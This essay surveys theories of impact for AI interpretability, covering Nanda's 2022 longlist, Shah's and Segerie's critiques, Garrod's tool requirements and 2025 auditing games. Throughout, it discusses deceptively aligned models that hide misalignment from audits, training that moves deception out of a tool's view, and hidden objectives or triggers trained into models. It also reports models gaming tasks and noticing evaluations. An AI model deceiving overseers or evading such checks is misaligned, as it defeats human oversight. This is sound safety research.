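# Beth Barnes's 2022 list of theories of impact for interpretability

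## Nanda's list of March 2022, which Barnes's post followed

"Another list of theories of impact for interpretability" is a short post that the AI researcher Beth Barnes published on 13 April 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. It lists ways that research into the inner workings of AI models might lower the risk of a catastrophe from AI. It drew one comment. The "another" in the title refers to a longer list that Neel Nanda, then a researcher at Anthropic, had published a month earlier. Several later writers extended or attacked Nanda's list.

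In 2022 Barnes worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, where she ran a new project on evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do and how dangerous it might be. In a job notice that September, ARC said one aim of the project was to develop metrics that AI companies could use in promises about training. A company whose model reached a certain level of capability would train nothing larger until it had reached a certain level of alignment. The project later became the organisation METR. METR's profile *Beth Barnes* lists her as founder and CEO and mentions earlier work with DeepMind's chief scientist and at OpenAI. She still contributes to METR's research, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) lists her as a contributor.

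In evaluations of this kind, testers mostly set a model tasks and watch what it does. Interpretability addresses the same worry by studying the model's internals.

### Interpretability and the need for a theory of impact

Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI model does by studying its internal workings. It is needed because nobody writes the procedure that a neural network follows. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the outputs are good, and the numbers come with no explanation. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to identify the mechanisms a network uses to compute its outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes its most ambitious form as a complete specification of the computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. Chris Olah, one of the field's early leaders, thought of this as something like turning a compiled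 program back into readable code, and accepted that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel.

The safety motive for interpretability comes from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The hardest case is deceptive alignment, in which a misaligned model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve its own aims later. Such a model would pass any behavioural test it recognised as one, so it's natural to want a way to examine its internals.

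A theory of impact goes beyond that motive by giving a causal story of how a line of research would lead to a good outcome, here a lower risk of catastrophe from AI. Researchers wanted such stories partly to choose what to work on. A post co-written by Dorner and Gavenčiak (2020) had already pointed out that different plans for aligning AI would benefit from different kinds of interpretability tool, so "more interpretability" was not much of a research priority by itself. Some people were also uneasy about whether the work would ever prove useful, and that unease has lasted. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues report "mounting concern" that much of the field's output has had no practical effect.

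### What is on the list

On 11 March 2022, Nanda published *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* to collect the arguments that were going around. Nanda did not work hard on the categories or claim that all the arguments were good. Several entries came from the researcher Evan Hubinger's earlier account of Olah's views. Olah's four routes were, in order, checking models before release, designing them deliberately instead of by trial and error, giving them feedback on their reasoning as well as their answers, and using them as "microscopes".

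Nanda promises 19 arguments in the introduction, but the text now has 20 numbered entries. He reports the ratings by number alone, and they cover entries 1 to 19 once each, omitting only the last. Two lines about "coordinating" are unnumbered sub-points of entry 6.

Several entries are about doing better research. Researchers who can look inside a model may find out why it gave a misaligned answer, which is far more informative than knowing only that it did (entry 1, a "force-multiplier" on alignment research). Understanding the principles behind how networks work might also let people extrapolate to systems that don't exist yet (2) and predict sudden jumps in ability (17). Nanda's example is induction heads, small circuits that help a language model continue a pattern it has already seen. They form abruptly during training, which is evidence that a model can gain a capability quickly. Entry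 14 is the less specific claim that it is hard to imagine a world in which understanding these systems would not help.

Auditing means checking a model for misalignment, usually after training and before release. Nanda calls it a "Mulligan", after golf's free second shot, because developers who find something wrong can discard the model and try again (3). In Hubinger's account, this works only if the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools. Auditing only for deception (4) is less demanding than a full audit. Auditors might manage it by examining random pieces of the model and working out what each does, and Nanda saw it as the fallback if interpretability turns out harder than hoped. In entry 19, the check happens during training, so that a developer can abandon a bad run before paying for all of it and try a different scheme. All this could take more labour than people can supply,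 so in entry 16 trustworthy AI systems of roughly human level interpret stronger ones.

Other entries would use interpretability during training. Human raters could reward a model for doing the right thing for the right reasons (7). When people use one model to help train its successor, they could check at every step that the current model is aligned (8). Watching a model as it trains might reveal misalignment before the model is capable enough to hide it (18). The most direct approach is to use an interpretability tool's output as part of the training signal (9). In Nanda's strong version of this idea, the tool is so good that no model can pass its checks without being aligned. In the weak version, a model could game the tool, but doing so would be hard enough that training would favour models that don't.

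Other entries concern people and institutions. Companies or countries that can inspect one another's systems have more reason to trust one another (5). Finding a feared failure inside a real model could persuade sceptics, draw in researchers, or make it easier to coordinate a slowdown (6). Inspection before release could become an expected part of due diligence (10), and regulators could write better rules if tools existed to check compliance (11). Two entries concern the culture of machine learning. A field used to understanding its models would know more about how they fail (12) and notice how much it did not understand (13). One reader thought entry 12 would do harm, since researchers who understand their models better can also make them more powerful faster. Olah had already conceded that interpretability would probably speed up capabilities, and was betting that the benefits were larger.

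Microscope AI (15) means training a model and then studying its internals to learn what it has discovered, instead of letting it act. Olah liked the contrast between Google Translate, which returns translations, and an interface that would give people access to all the linguistic knowledge inside Google Translate. People would act on the knowledge themselves, so nobody would need to deploy an agent. Olah did not expect this to compete with agents commercially and had more hope for the other routes.

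Entry 20, which Nanda credits to Tao Lin, addresses eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, even where humans cannot check the answer. Training can produce either a reporter that says what the model knows or one that says what a human would believe, and the two give the same answers wherever humans can check. Lin proposed penalising a model according to the length of the shortest explanation of its behaviour. An honest reporter looks up the model's own concept of the fact and outputs it, so a reporter that looks up the fact and then processes it further should take longer to explain. One objection in the comments, which seems to me to have no easy answer, is that a reporter that imitates humans may never need to look up the fact, so its explanation need not be longer.

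[Correction: the last sentence above should begin "One objection in the comments has no easy answer:".]

### The ratings

Nanda suggested that readers score each entry out of ten to find out quickly what they believed. He had already tried this with a small discussion group, which ranked the entries as follows.

| Rank | Theory | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Force-multiplier on alignment research | 1 |
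| 2 | Auditing for deception | 4 |
| 3 | Auditing | 3 |
| 4 | Empirical evidence for or against threat models | 6 |
| 5 | Informed oversight | 8 |
| 6 | Intervening on training | 18 |
| 7 | Better prediction of future systems | 2 |
| 8 | Improving human feedback | 7 |
| 9 | Training AIs to interpret other AIs | 16 |
| 10 | Auditing a training run | 19 |
| 11 | Forecasting discontinuities | 17 |
| 12 | Norm setting | 10 |
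| 13 | Interpretability tools in the loss function | 9 |
| 14 | Cultural shift 1 (better understanding) | 12 |
| 15 | Epistemic learned helplessness | 14 |
| 16 | Cultural shift 2 (visible ignorance) | 13 |
| 17 | Microscope AI | 15 |
| 18 | Enabling regulation | 11 |
| 19 | Enabling coordination between actors | 5 |

Nanda warned that the participants' scores were "very off-the-cuff hot takes" that nobody should take seriously or expect them to stand by. The order is still of some interest as a record of what they favored. Theories that researchers could pursue by themselves scored well, and those that depend on governments or rival companies mostly scored badly, though evidence about threat models came fourth even though part of its value lies in persuading other people. Auditing a finished model was the most controversial of the high-scoring theories. A reader who later did the same exercise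 rated cooperation and trust, which the group had placed last, much higher.

### Nanda and Shah on auditing and training

The disagreement behind that controversy interested Nanda more than any other in the discussion. Nanda was hopeful about using interpretability tools to audit finished models but doubted that a tool would keep working if it were used in training. Ordinary training scores a model's outputs and gives it no feedback on how its thoughts are represented internally, so a model could become very good at deceiving people who read its outputs without any practice in deceiving people who read its internals. Nanda compared this to having your mind read by sophisticated aliens and having no idea how to think a deceptive thought that they would miss.

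Putting the tool in the training loop removes this protection. Suppose that training minimises

total loss = task loss + λ × D,

where D is the tool's reading of how deceptive the model's internal activity looks, and λ sets how heavily that reading counts. Making the model less deceptive lowers D. Moving the deception into a form that the tool cannot recognise lowers D as well, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

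Others in the group held the reverse view, for two reasons. First, hiding from a scan might not be so hard. A model could get into the habit of following stored conclusions without examining them, and use its rare deceptive moments to store conclusions that would lead to misaligned actions later, when no deceptive thought was present to detect. Second, although a sophisticated deceiver could fool the tool, training might only produce one by first producing clumsy deceivers that the tool can detect. In that case, penalizing the clumsy ones may keep training from ever producing a sophisticated one.

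Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who replied in the comments, also preferred using interpretability in the training loop, but for a different reason. He argued that an audit makes no difference if the model is fine. If the model is dangerous, its developer holds it back, but another developer with worse tools or less care releases a dangerous model instead. The audit then helps only if its findings persuade others to stop too. For that to happen, people had to be uncertain about the risk beforehand, the tools had to produce evidence that convinced most of them, and the time gained had to be enough to make the difference. A tool in the training loop has to meet fewer conditions, since it only has to prevent deception that training would otherwise produce. Shah granted that counting conditions doesn't replace estimating their probabilities, and that a developer could use both approaches,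 with one method inside the loop and a mechanistic audit at the end.

Another commenter added that if a model fails an audit and its developers do not understand why it went wrong, they will probably get the same result when they try again. On this view, an audit works best as quality control for developers who already have good reason to trust their methods. A defender of auditing answered that the tools might spread to every major lab, or that a lab with a comfortable lead might have time to fix what it found. Shah agreed that this was plausible.

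On 26 March 2023 Shah added a partial revision. He wrote that the original comment had undersold auditing, because rivals who know that a developer audits its models deeply have less reason to fear a reckless release, and so less reason to race. He had no strong opinion on how such effects would play out. The discussion group had ranked effects of this kind last.

Nanda and Shah could both be right, because Nanda's argument is about whether a tool keeps giving true readings and Shah's is about what anyone can do with a true reading. In that case, audits would detect deception reliably but change little, while using the tool in the training loop would change a great deal if its readings stayed true. Entry 19 falls between these two uses. A developer who checks a run partway and abandons it is selecting among a few runs, which puts much less pressure on the tool than millions of training steps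 would.

### How Nanda later saw the list

Other researchers used Nanda's list. *How interpretability can be impactful*, a July 2022 post, took most of its ideas from Nanda and assessed the mechanism behind each and how large its effect could be. *Impact stories for model internals* (2023) turned the idea into a workshop exercise for researchers who were excited about the field but needed help stating their aims. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie began *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023) as a critique of Nanda's post and then widened its scope.

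In a 2024 review of the post, Nanda wrote that it had taken one to three hours and was well worth the time. Nanda thought some of the theories mattered much more than others, but that the main point, that interpretability could help in many ways, "basically stands". Nanda largely agreed with Shah's and Richard Ngo's replies to Segerie, and wavered on whether researchers should think about theories of impact from day to day or just do good science and pursue the useful results within reach. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue in which Nanda took part, is stricter, holding that research needs either measurable progress on some task or a clear argument that it will eventually be useful, though not a carefully reasoned chain from result to benefit. Nanda preferred to keep several theories in mind, since a plan that reasons backwards from a single one is fragile.

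## What Barnes's list of April 2022 says and adds

Barnes's post attracted much less attention than Nanda's. Barnes's author page shows 33 points for it, a tally of readers' votes. Nanda's list has 128 points and 41 comments in *Interpretability (ML & AI)*, an index of posts on LessWrong, a forum closely linked to the Alignment Forum. Barnes had written about interpretability once before, in a December 2021 post called "Reverse-engineering using interpretability".

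A search found neither the text of Barnes's list nor any later work that quotes it, so this section omits its entries and does not cover which of Nanda's theories she repeated, which she left out or what she added.

Connall Garrod's *How interpretability can be impactful* is useful for judging any list of this kind because it describes what each of Nanda's theories would require of the tools. Some of the theories need near-perfect tools, while others could work with tools that explain only a little.

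Garrod first asks how much of a model a tool covers. A comprehensive tool can check for a property anywhere in the model, while a partial tool can check only some of it. Either kind is stronger if it can check for more properties. The tool's cost and any loss in the model's performance also matter. A tool also has to be reliable, meaning it works on different models and keeps working under pressure from a deceptive model or from training itself.

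The tools also come in three types: inspection tools, which examine a model as it is; training-enforced tools, which push a model to become readable as it learns; and architectures that are readable by design.

### What an audit would need

Auditing a finished model requires a comprehensive tool, because the misalignment could be in any part of it. Developers can relax this standard a little, because an audit that rejects some aligned models is still useful if every model that passes is aligned. They then need extra training runs, and they may lose the best-performing aligned models.

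Some invented numbers show how much depends on the models going into the audit. Let p be the share of training runs that produce an aligned model, q the chance that an aligned model passes, and f the chance that a misaligned one passes. If the runs are independent, the average number of runs needed to get a pass is

1 / (pq + (1 − p)f),

and the chance that a model which passes is misaligned is

(1 − p)f / (pq + (1 − p)f).

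Suppose the tool passes 90% of aligned models and only 1% of misaligned ones. If half of all training runs produce an aligned model, the developer needs about two runs to get a model that passes, and roughly one in ninety passing models is misaligned. If only a tenth of runs produce an aligned model, the developer needs about ten runs, and one in eleven passing models is misaligned, even though the tool is equally accurate. This supports the commenter on Nanda's post who thought that audits worked best as quality control for developers with good reason to trust their methods.

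Garrod took the bad case seriously, citing arguments that training tends to favour deceptive models. A leading company might not be willing to train one large model after another until one passed. The figure of 1% is also optimistic if the model is trying to pass. A model that has worked out that its training will end might also work out, without being told, that an audit comes next. Garrod concluded that the tools would have to be almost perfectly reliable, and called relying on them against a competent deceiver "a precarious position".

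Nanda had hoped that auditing only for deception would be easier. It might be, if networks turn out to be modular and researchers can show that deception could arise in only one module, since they would then need to understand only that module. But a misaligned model may not be deceptive yet. Because of a reasoning mistake, it might not conclude that deception would serve its aims until new information after release leads it to correct the mistake. Such a model would pass the audit because it was not deceptive at the time. To catch it, auditors would probably have to identify its aims, so auditing only for deception would save much less work.

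### Catching the problem earlier

Entries 18 and 19 of Nanda's list propose checking during training, which eases the hiding problem. This need not cost more overall, since the money saved by abandoning runs can pay for using the tool more often.

Developers could save more by checking for something that has to come before deception. Garrod's example is the loss of myopia. A myopic model optimizes only for its current output, so it has no reason to behave well now for the sake of what it can do later. If a model needs at least k training steps to become deceptive after losing its myopia, checking for myopia every k steps is enough. If k were 1,000, a run of a million steps would need about a thousand checks.

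This also helps with the model that becomes deceptive only after release, provided its myopia is stable. But myopic models may not perform well enough for anyone to want them, and the developer has to know k, or at least have a safe lower estimate of it.

The same idea gives a way to use interpretability in the training loop, a use that Nanda distrusted and Shah preferred. In the version Garrod describes, an overseer uses the tools to look for situations in which the model would misbehave, and the results become part of the training signal. The overseer can be a human working with copies of the model, so that the overseer improves as the model does. A model can score badly because it is misaligned or because the overseer cannot understand it well enough to tell whether it is. Training therefore pushes the model to become more readable as well as better aligned.

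If the overseer penalises the loss of myopia, training can correct the model while it is in what Hubinger calls a buffer zone, no longer myopic but not yet deceptive. In that zone, the model isn't trying to fool the tool. Training could still produce a model that only looks myopic, but Garrod thought this an easier problem than a deceptive model, because training is a simple search that moves in small steps and a deceptive model is a capable opponent. As in Nanda's weak version of the idea, real myopia only has to be easier for training to reach than a way of fooling the tool.

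That seems right, though Garrod supports it by argument and not by experiment. It also means that the tool again needs to be comprehensive, since training can move unwanted reasoning into any part the tool does not cover.

Developers might avoid this pressure by using the tools only to learn how training works. They could study a model at many points in a run, find out which data or design choices led it towards the wrong aim, and change those, without ever using the tools' readings in the training signal. But training's built-in tendencies to favour some solutions over others are also a large part of why networks perform well on new data, so changing them could ruin the model. Some important properties might also appear only in very advanced systems, too late for anyone to study how they arose.

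### Uses that need less from the tools

Gathering evidence about threat models demands much less of interpretability tools. Researchers can look for deception in the simplest model capable of it, which may be bad at hiding it, rather than in the most capable model available. The tool still has to rule out more mundane explanations, such as a bug or a quirk of the training data. Inspection tools suit this best, because if researchers had used a special training method to make the model readable, sceptics could blame that method for the results.

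Help with alignment research needs even less, since any new knowledge about why a model went wrong may be useful. Modest findings can also help with prediction. Researchers can see that a network is divided into modules without knowing what every module does, and the finding is useful if it also holds for larger networks. Garrod discusses scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's average error and its size, data and computing power. They predict the error well but not when a particular ability will appear, and looking inside the model might help explain why.

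Researchers have already used a tool to find something that people might not have thought to test for. When they examined CLIP, a model that matches images with text, they found neurons that responded to religion, race, age, pregnancy and mental illness, among other things. Some of the ways the model used them were worrying. Bias was a familiar problem, but a tester who listed categories in advance could easily have missed several of these.

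The theories about institutions depend on tools that are cheap and work on many kinds of model. People will not come to expect inspection as standard if it is available only for worse or more expensive products. For regulation, an outside auditor would need a tool that is comprehensive as well as practical. Garrod repeats the researcher Andrew Critch's point that companies working with synthetic viruses have to follow standard protocols and submit to outside audits, while companies building powerful AI had no equivalent requirements.

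Successful interpretability research could also do harm. A company might develop explanations that persuade customers without being accurate. Rivals who could inspect one another's models might discover how close the race was and take more risks to win it. Interpretability might also help researchers overcome an obstacle to building more capable models, and the tools might then stop working on those models.

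### One imagined tool

Suppose researchers build a tool that shows, when a chatbot agrees with a user, whether the chatbot reached its answer from the facts or copied the user's stated opinion. The tool is right 95% of the time on ordinary models, takes an hour per answer and covers only the parts of the network involved in this behaviour. The table applies the requirements above to this tool, and the verdicts are illustrative.

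| Nanda's theory | Would the tool serve it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Force-multiplier on alignment research (1) | Yes | It separates ignorance from flattery, which need different remedies |
| Evidence about threat models (6) | Partly | It could show a model favouring approval over accuracy, but not planning to deceive |
| Better prediction of future systems (2) | Perhaps | It helps only if larger models use the same mechanism |
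| Improving human feedback (7) | On a small sample | An hour per answer is too slow for routine use |
| Auditing (3) | No | Misalignment could be in the parts it does not cover |
| Auditing for deception (4) | No | A model can deceive without copying anyone's opinion |
| Interpretability tools in the loss function (9) | Not safely | Training could move the flattery to where the tool cannot see it |
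| Norm setting (10) | No | It is too slow and answers only one question |
| Microscope AI (15) | No | It shows where an answer came from, not what the model has learned about the world |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (20) | Very little | It can show that an answer is copied without revealing what the model knows |

The last row comes closest to a case where the imagined tool would help. In the standard illustration of the problem, a model predicts what a security camera will show, and some actions would tamper with the camera so that the picture looks good whatever is happening. The model may contain information about the tampering even though the picture doesn't show it. A questioner needs only that information, not a full account of the network. The imagined tool could warn that the model's reassuring answer merely repeated what the questioner already thought, but the questioner still wouldn't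 know whether anyone had tampered with the camera.

Making the tool faster would change some of these verdicts. If it took a second per answer, human raters could use it routinely, but they would then be training the model against the tool's readings and would have to watch for flattery reappearing where the tool doesn't detect it. A faster tool would not help with the audits. Those would require the researchers to extend the tool to the rest of the network and to other kinds of misalignment, and then show that it still worked on a model trying to defeat it.

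## The challenge to these theories in 2023 and 2024

In *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, published on 17 August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, questioned whether interpretability tools were needed at all, whereas Garrod had asked what each theory would require of them. Segerie went through nearly all of Nanda's entries. He wanted some people to continue the research but thought it attracted far too many. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety, were about interpretability. One of ARENA's organisers replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering, and that students had chosen interpretability because they had spent time around people who worked on it.

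### Whether other methods would do better

Segerie's broadest argument is that researchers should work on interpretability only where it serves a goal better than other methods would, and that more direct methods exist for most of the goals on Nanda's list. If both premises hold, most people who do interpretability to make AI safer should work on something else.

Segerie argued case by case. In 2023, people audited chatbots by talking to them, and interpretability had not helped anyone find the prompts that got around GPT's safeguards (entry 3). People can work directly on governance to build trust between rival developers (5). Developers can train models on their written reasoning steps to get them to do the right thing for the right reasons (7). Outreach and benchmarks would change the culture of machine learning faster (12 and 13). Segerie also disputed Nanda's example of better prediction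 (2). Researchers had noticed the sudden jump in ability by measuring the model's error during training and by asking it to copy random sequences. By looking inside the model, they learned only that induction heads formed at the same time. As for microscope AI (15), Go players learn from a program's moves, and a study of the chess program AlphaZero had searched its internals only for concepts that people already had.

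If the argument is sound, it removes all seven of these as reasons to put interpretability first. It would also remove part of entry 6, because a model's behaviour alone can persuade people that it is deceptive. The argument doesn't show that any of the theories is false. Segerie accepted entry 1, help with alignment research, but only if the other theories succeeded. That condition seems too strict, because entry 1 requires little of the tools.

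The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to this whole way of judging research. He argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thought interpretability was worth doing simply because it was the best bet for a principled understanding of how deep learning works. Segerie answered that this defence would justify too much, and that the benefits still have to be weighed against the harms. In a further comment on *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, Ngo suggested looking for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, where researchers get quick feedback from reality. Plenty of research would fail that test. His argument is a more careful version of Nanda's entry 14, that understanding these systems is bound to help somehow. It is a good reason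 for some people to study networks without a detailed plan, but it doesn't settle how many, and Ngo agreed that junior researchers were probably overdoing it.

Shah, who worked at Google DeepMind, hoped interpretability would give researchers new abilities they could use to build alignment techniques. In debate, for example, where AI systems argue against each other, each could criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments, though Shah was unsure how much this would add to cross-examination. He also wanted researchers to try their tools on practical tasks, because people who have misunderstood a model will fail at them.

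Segerie also worried, as Olah and Garrod had, that interpretability might speed up capabilities, and added that it could give developers a false sense of control. Using the tools in training (9) seemed especially dangerous to Segerie, partly because the model might learn to game them, as Nanda had feared. Shah replied that these objections apply to any technique for building aligned models, and that if Segerie really wanted a very long pause in AI development, the title should have been "against almost every theory of impact of alignment". Segerie agreed that most alignment work mattered less than governance, and said interpretability had been a convenient, narrow subject for practising writing.

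### Whether a list of features can show that a model is safe

Nanda used the term "enumerative safety" for the idea that researchers might list every feature in a model (every concept or property its internal activity represents) and check the list for anything dangerous. Segerie thought this was hopeless because whether a model is dangerous depends on how its features work together and on what the model does in its surroundings. A list of features leaves that out, so even a complete list of harmless-looking features would not show that the model was safe.

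A network with a channel that responds to pictures of guns may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising guns. The abilities that worry people may consist of ordinary parts. A model that understands its own situation probably has features for the date, its location and what its users need, and removing those would make it less useful. Some of the reasoning may be outside the network, as when a model looks up a recipe and follows it. Researchers also couldn't just check neurons one at a time, because networks seem to spread each feature across many neurons and there was no agreed definition of a feature.

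If this is right, it defeats entry 4 as Nanda stated it, where auditors examine random pieces of a model for signs of deception. It also defeats any version of entries 3, 18 and 19 that checks a model by going through its features. Having other AI systems do the checking (16) would cover more features without making the result more conclusive. But a positive finding could still be useful. If a feature became active whenever a model lied, that would be a reason to look more closely.

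Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, debated Segerie in public on 23 September 2023. In the transcript, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), Bushnaq agrees that most published interpretability is very bad, and blames the habit of treating neurons as the basic units. He compares this to trying to work out what a laptop is doing by looking for the one transistor responsible for Safari. Understanding the laptop would instead require translating the transistors' activity back into something like program code.

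Bushnaq thought such a translation existed for neural networks because they do well on data they have never seen. A network with more parameters than training examples could memorise the examples, and would then fail on new ones. Since these networks often succeed on new examples, the procedure they follow must have a description much shorter than the list of their parameters.

Segerie was doubtful, and pointed to a well-known study of how GPT-2, a small language model, decides whether to continue a sentence with "John" or "Mary". The circuit found in that study was already huge, yet it accounted for only part of the model's performance and didn't cover why the model expected a name at all. Some knowledge, like the chess endgames that strong players memorise, might have no short description. Bushnaq replied that researchers could treat memorised facts as a database and concentrate on how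 the rest of the network uses it. His argument makes it likely that a shorter description exists, but gives much less reason to think that people could find or read it, because something much shorter than 175 billion parameters can still be extremely long.

### Tackling deception by other means

Deception was the main motive for much of the field. Segerie argued that the tools of 2023 were nowhere near able to detect a deceptive model, citing Hubinger's ranking of interpretability technology in eight levels. Only the two highest levels offered any help against deception, and Segerie put the field at level 2. Segerie also argued that other methods could already make progress on deception, so people worried about it should try those first. Hubinger had also pointed out that a deceptively aligned model need not be thinking about deception when somebody examines it, just as a factory cleaning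 robot has no plans for a jungle.

The other methods included checking a model's answers for consistency, building small deceptive models to study, and watching for things that deception requires, such as long-term goals. Segerie preferred to make deception unlikely from the start by building systems that reason in plain English that people can read. The researcher Fabien Roger had proposed hypotheses under which the first AI systems of about human level would have to reason largely in readable text. Roger gave them a 20% chance of being true, and Segerie about 60%.

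If the argument is sound, it defeats entry 4 and weakens entries 3, 8, 18 and 19 when the model they are meant to catch is deceptive. Hubinger replied that Segerie had quoted only half of his view, which was that detecting deception with interpretability is very hard but the alternatives are even harder. Studying deception does not by itself discourage it, and a model need not write its deception down in readable form. Hubinger also expected good safety evaluations, the kind of work Barnes was doing, to need interpretability. Ngo raised a related objection to Segerie's hope for AI that is safe by design. He thought developers could achieve this only by understanding what goes on inside networks.

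### How much of a model an explanation has to cover

*Impact stories for model internals*, from September 2023, gave researchers a way to ask such questions about their own work. It lists eleven possible uses and considers how much people would have to understand for each, how much of the model they would have to explain, and whether they needed to look inside the model at all. How much they would have to explain depends on what a search finds. A crude method is enough if it finds a dangerous ability, but finding nothing is reassuring only if the search was extremely thorough. The workshop's participants were keenest on auditing, removing unwanted knowledge from models, eliciting latent knowledge and general scientific understanding. They also liked the idea of flagging answers that a model reaches in an unusual way, even if nobody knows what the usual way is.

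Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, took up the question of coverage that December in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue with Nanda and Oliver Habryka. One way to test an explanation is to replace part of a model with whatever the explanation predicts for that part, and see how much of the performance survives. The score is

share explained = (B − E) / (B − M),

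where M is the original model's loss (its average error in predicting text), E is the loss after the replacement, and B is the loss of a very crude baseline, such as predicting each word from the one before it.

A high score can be misleading. Suppose the baseline's loss is 5.00, the old model's is 2.06 and the new model's is 2.00. An explanation of the new model that gives a loss of 2.06 scores 2.94/3.00, or 98%, but the explained version predicts text no better than the old model did. The missing 2% might contain everything the new model can do that the old one couldn't. An explanation that scores 90% has a loss of 2.30, which is much worse than the old model's.

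Greenblatt roughly estimated that this was the size of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then the leading model. An explanation of GPT-4 that scored below 98% might therefore cover only things that had never been a safety concern. Both models are long out of date, but the argument applies to any new model whose average error is slightly lower than its predecessor's.

Actual explanations scored far lower, even for single components of small models. Greenblatt and Shlegeris estimated that code that did only what induction heads were supposed to do would recover 10–20% of what those heads contributed. Nanda's best example was a component of GPT-2 Small that makes the model less likely to repeat earlier words. The explanation recovered 77% of the component's effect, and a more specific version of the explanation recovered 30–40%.

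Nanda found the argument about GPT-4 compelling but did not accept that explanations had to reach 99%. He thought the difference between the two models came mostly from a few crucial places where GPT-4 was right and GPT-3.5 was wrong, which researchers could study. The replacement procedure can also disturb a model, so some of the missing performance may come from the measurement method. Shlegeris saw no reason to assume this when the explanation might be wrong.

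Greenblatt had considered the targeted approach. On one set of programming problems, GPT-4 solved 50% and GPT-3.5 solved 20%. An explanation of GPT-4 that could solve 40% would cover two thirds of the gap, so it would have to include things GPT-3.5 could not do. But Greenblatt expected this to be hard because solving the problems involves so much of the model, which is much the same reason that reaching 98% on ordinary text is hard.

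In the comments, Shah doubted that interpretability had to meet the 99% standard to be useful. The researcher John Wentworth thought high precision was the right aim, but that researchers could work towards it in useful steps. If they found a small set of variables inside a model that almost completely determined a later part of its computation, they could rule out everything else as a direct influence on it, even before knowing what the variables meant.

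Greenblatt saw no plausible way to get from this research to an audit for deception. If most of a model is unexplained, the deception could be in the unexplained part. Even a complete explanation might be a huge program whose parts each made sense but together produced deception in a way nobody foresaw. The tools would also be hard to test, because researchers would have to try them on models deliberately made deceptive. If the people making those models could use only simple methods, the deception might be unrealistically easy to find, but if they could use any method, they could design a model to defeat the tools.

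For these reasons, Greenblatt did not expect evidence from mechanistic interpretability to cut the odds of deceptive alignment by more than a factor of ten, even if the research went well. Someone who initially saw a 20% chance that a model was deceptive would still see at least a 2.4% chance.

One commenter, Roger Dearnaley, was more hopeful about Nanda's idea of examining random pieces. If deception involved at least 1% of a model's circuits, a few hundred random samples should find it. With 300 samples, the chance of including at least one such circuit is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If deception involved only one circuit in ten thousand, the chance would be about 3%. The method also depends on auditors recognising a deceptive circuit when they see one, and Segerie's argument about features gives reason to doubt that they would.

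Finding deception might be easier than ruling it out. Habryka suggested asking a model an innocuous question and watching for internal activity related to murder or deception. Greenblatt replied that a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise such activity, could do this without reverse engineering. Shlegeris thought just asking the model questions was reasonably likely to work.

Sam Marks, another commenter, thought that a probe might not be enough for eliciting latent knowledge (20), because it might pick up what people believe instead of what is true. Researchers might separate the two by checking which of the model's features depend on its reasoning about people. Greenblatt worried, however, that they would find something like 30,000 features that all looked a bit like truth.

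Greenblatt still called the field a reasonable bet for some resources and wanted projects that compared it fairly with other methods. One such project would be to explain why a chatbot refuses requests, then use the explanation to write innocent-looking requests that it would refuse. The dialogue ended without agreement on the main claims.

### Segerie's later review

Around the end of 2024, Segerie reviewed *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* and graded its claims. Segerie now found the field more promising, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods for steering models through their internal activity. Segerie no longer thought useful interpretability would be too dangerous to publish, and admitted undervaluing the benefit of understanding models better, which had been Ngo's point. Researchers had also found new chess concepts inside AlphaZero and taught them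 to skilled players. This was a success for something like microscope AI, though Segerie expected future general-purpose systems to teach people such things directly.

Segerie now thought it had been a little too strong to call auditing for deception "out of reach", and preferred to say that it was much simpler without interpretability. Simple probes had done surprisingly well at catching models trained to misbehave in response to a particular trigger. Listing features now looked less hopeless, but Segerie still doubted that it could show a model was safe. If researchers examined one of these trigger-trained models using only text without the trigger, they might find no feature related to deception.

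Segerie, who had since co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, still had much the same priorities. The review says that no mechanistic technique had clearly beaten ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model, although it mentions that the company Sieve reported doing so with sparse autoencoders. Segerie thought that AI companies' safety policies and alarming demonstrations of what models could do had reduced risk more than interpretability had. The review repeats the original post's claim that enough coordination between developers would prevent a catastrophe, which no amount of interpretability could guarantee.

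## How results of 2025 and 2026 bear on the theories

By 2025 researchers could test some of these theories. Models had started gaming their tasks and noticing when they were being evaluated, which gave researchers behaviour worth investigating. Researchers had also become better at training a particular kind of misbehaviour into a model, so they knew in advance what an investigation should find. Interpretability helped in several of the tests, though the simplest tools often matched or beat the elaborate ones.

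### Audits of real and deliberately flawed models

In March 2025 Anthropic tried auditing, entry 3 on Nanda's list, as a game between teams. A red team used extra training to give a model a hidden objective. Several blue teams, who did not know the objective, then had to find out what was wrong with the model. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that multiple blue teams succeeded, and that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

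This counts in favour of auditing, but it was an easier test than a real audit. The blue teams knew there was a flaw to find, so they never had to decide whether a model that looked fine really was fine. Greenblatt saw no plausible method for that step. It also doesn't follow that the teams who used interpretability needed it. On the other hand, an exercise like this may make methods that only read a model's text look more effective than they would be on a released model. Companies train released models hard to come across as friendly assistants, and research models get much less of that training.

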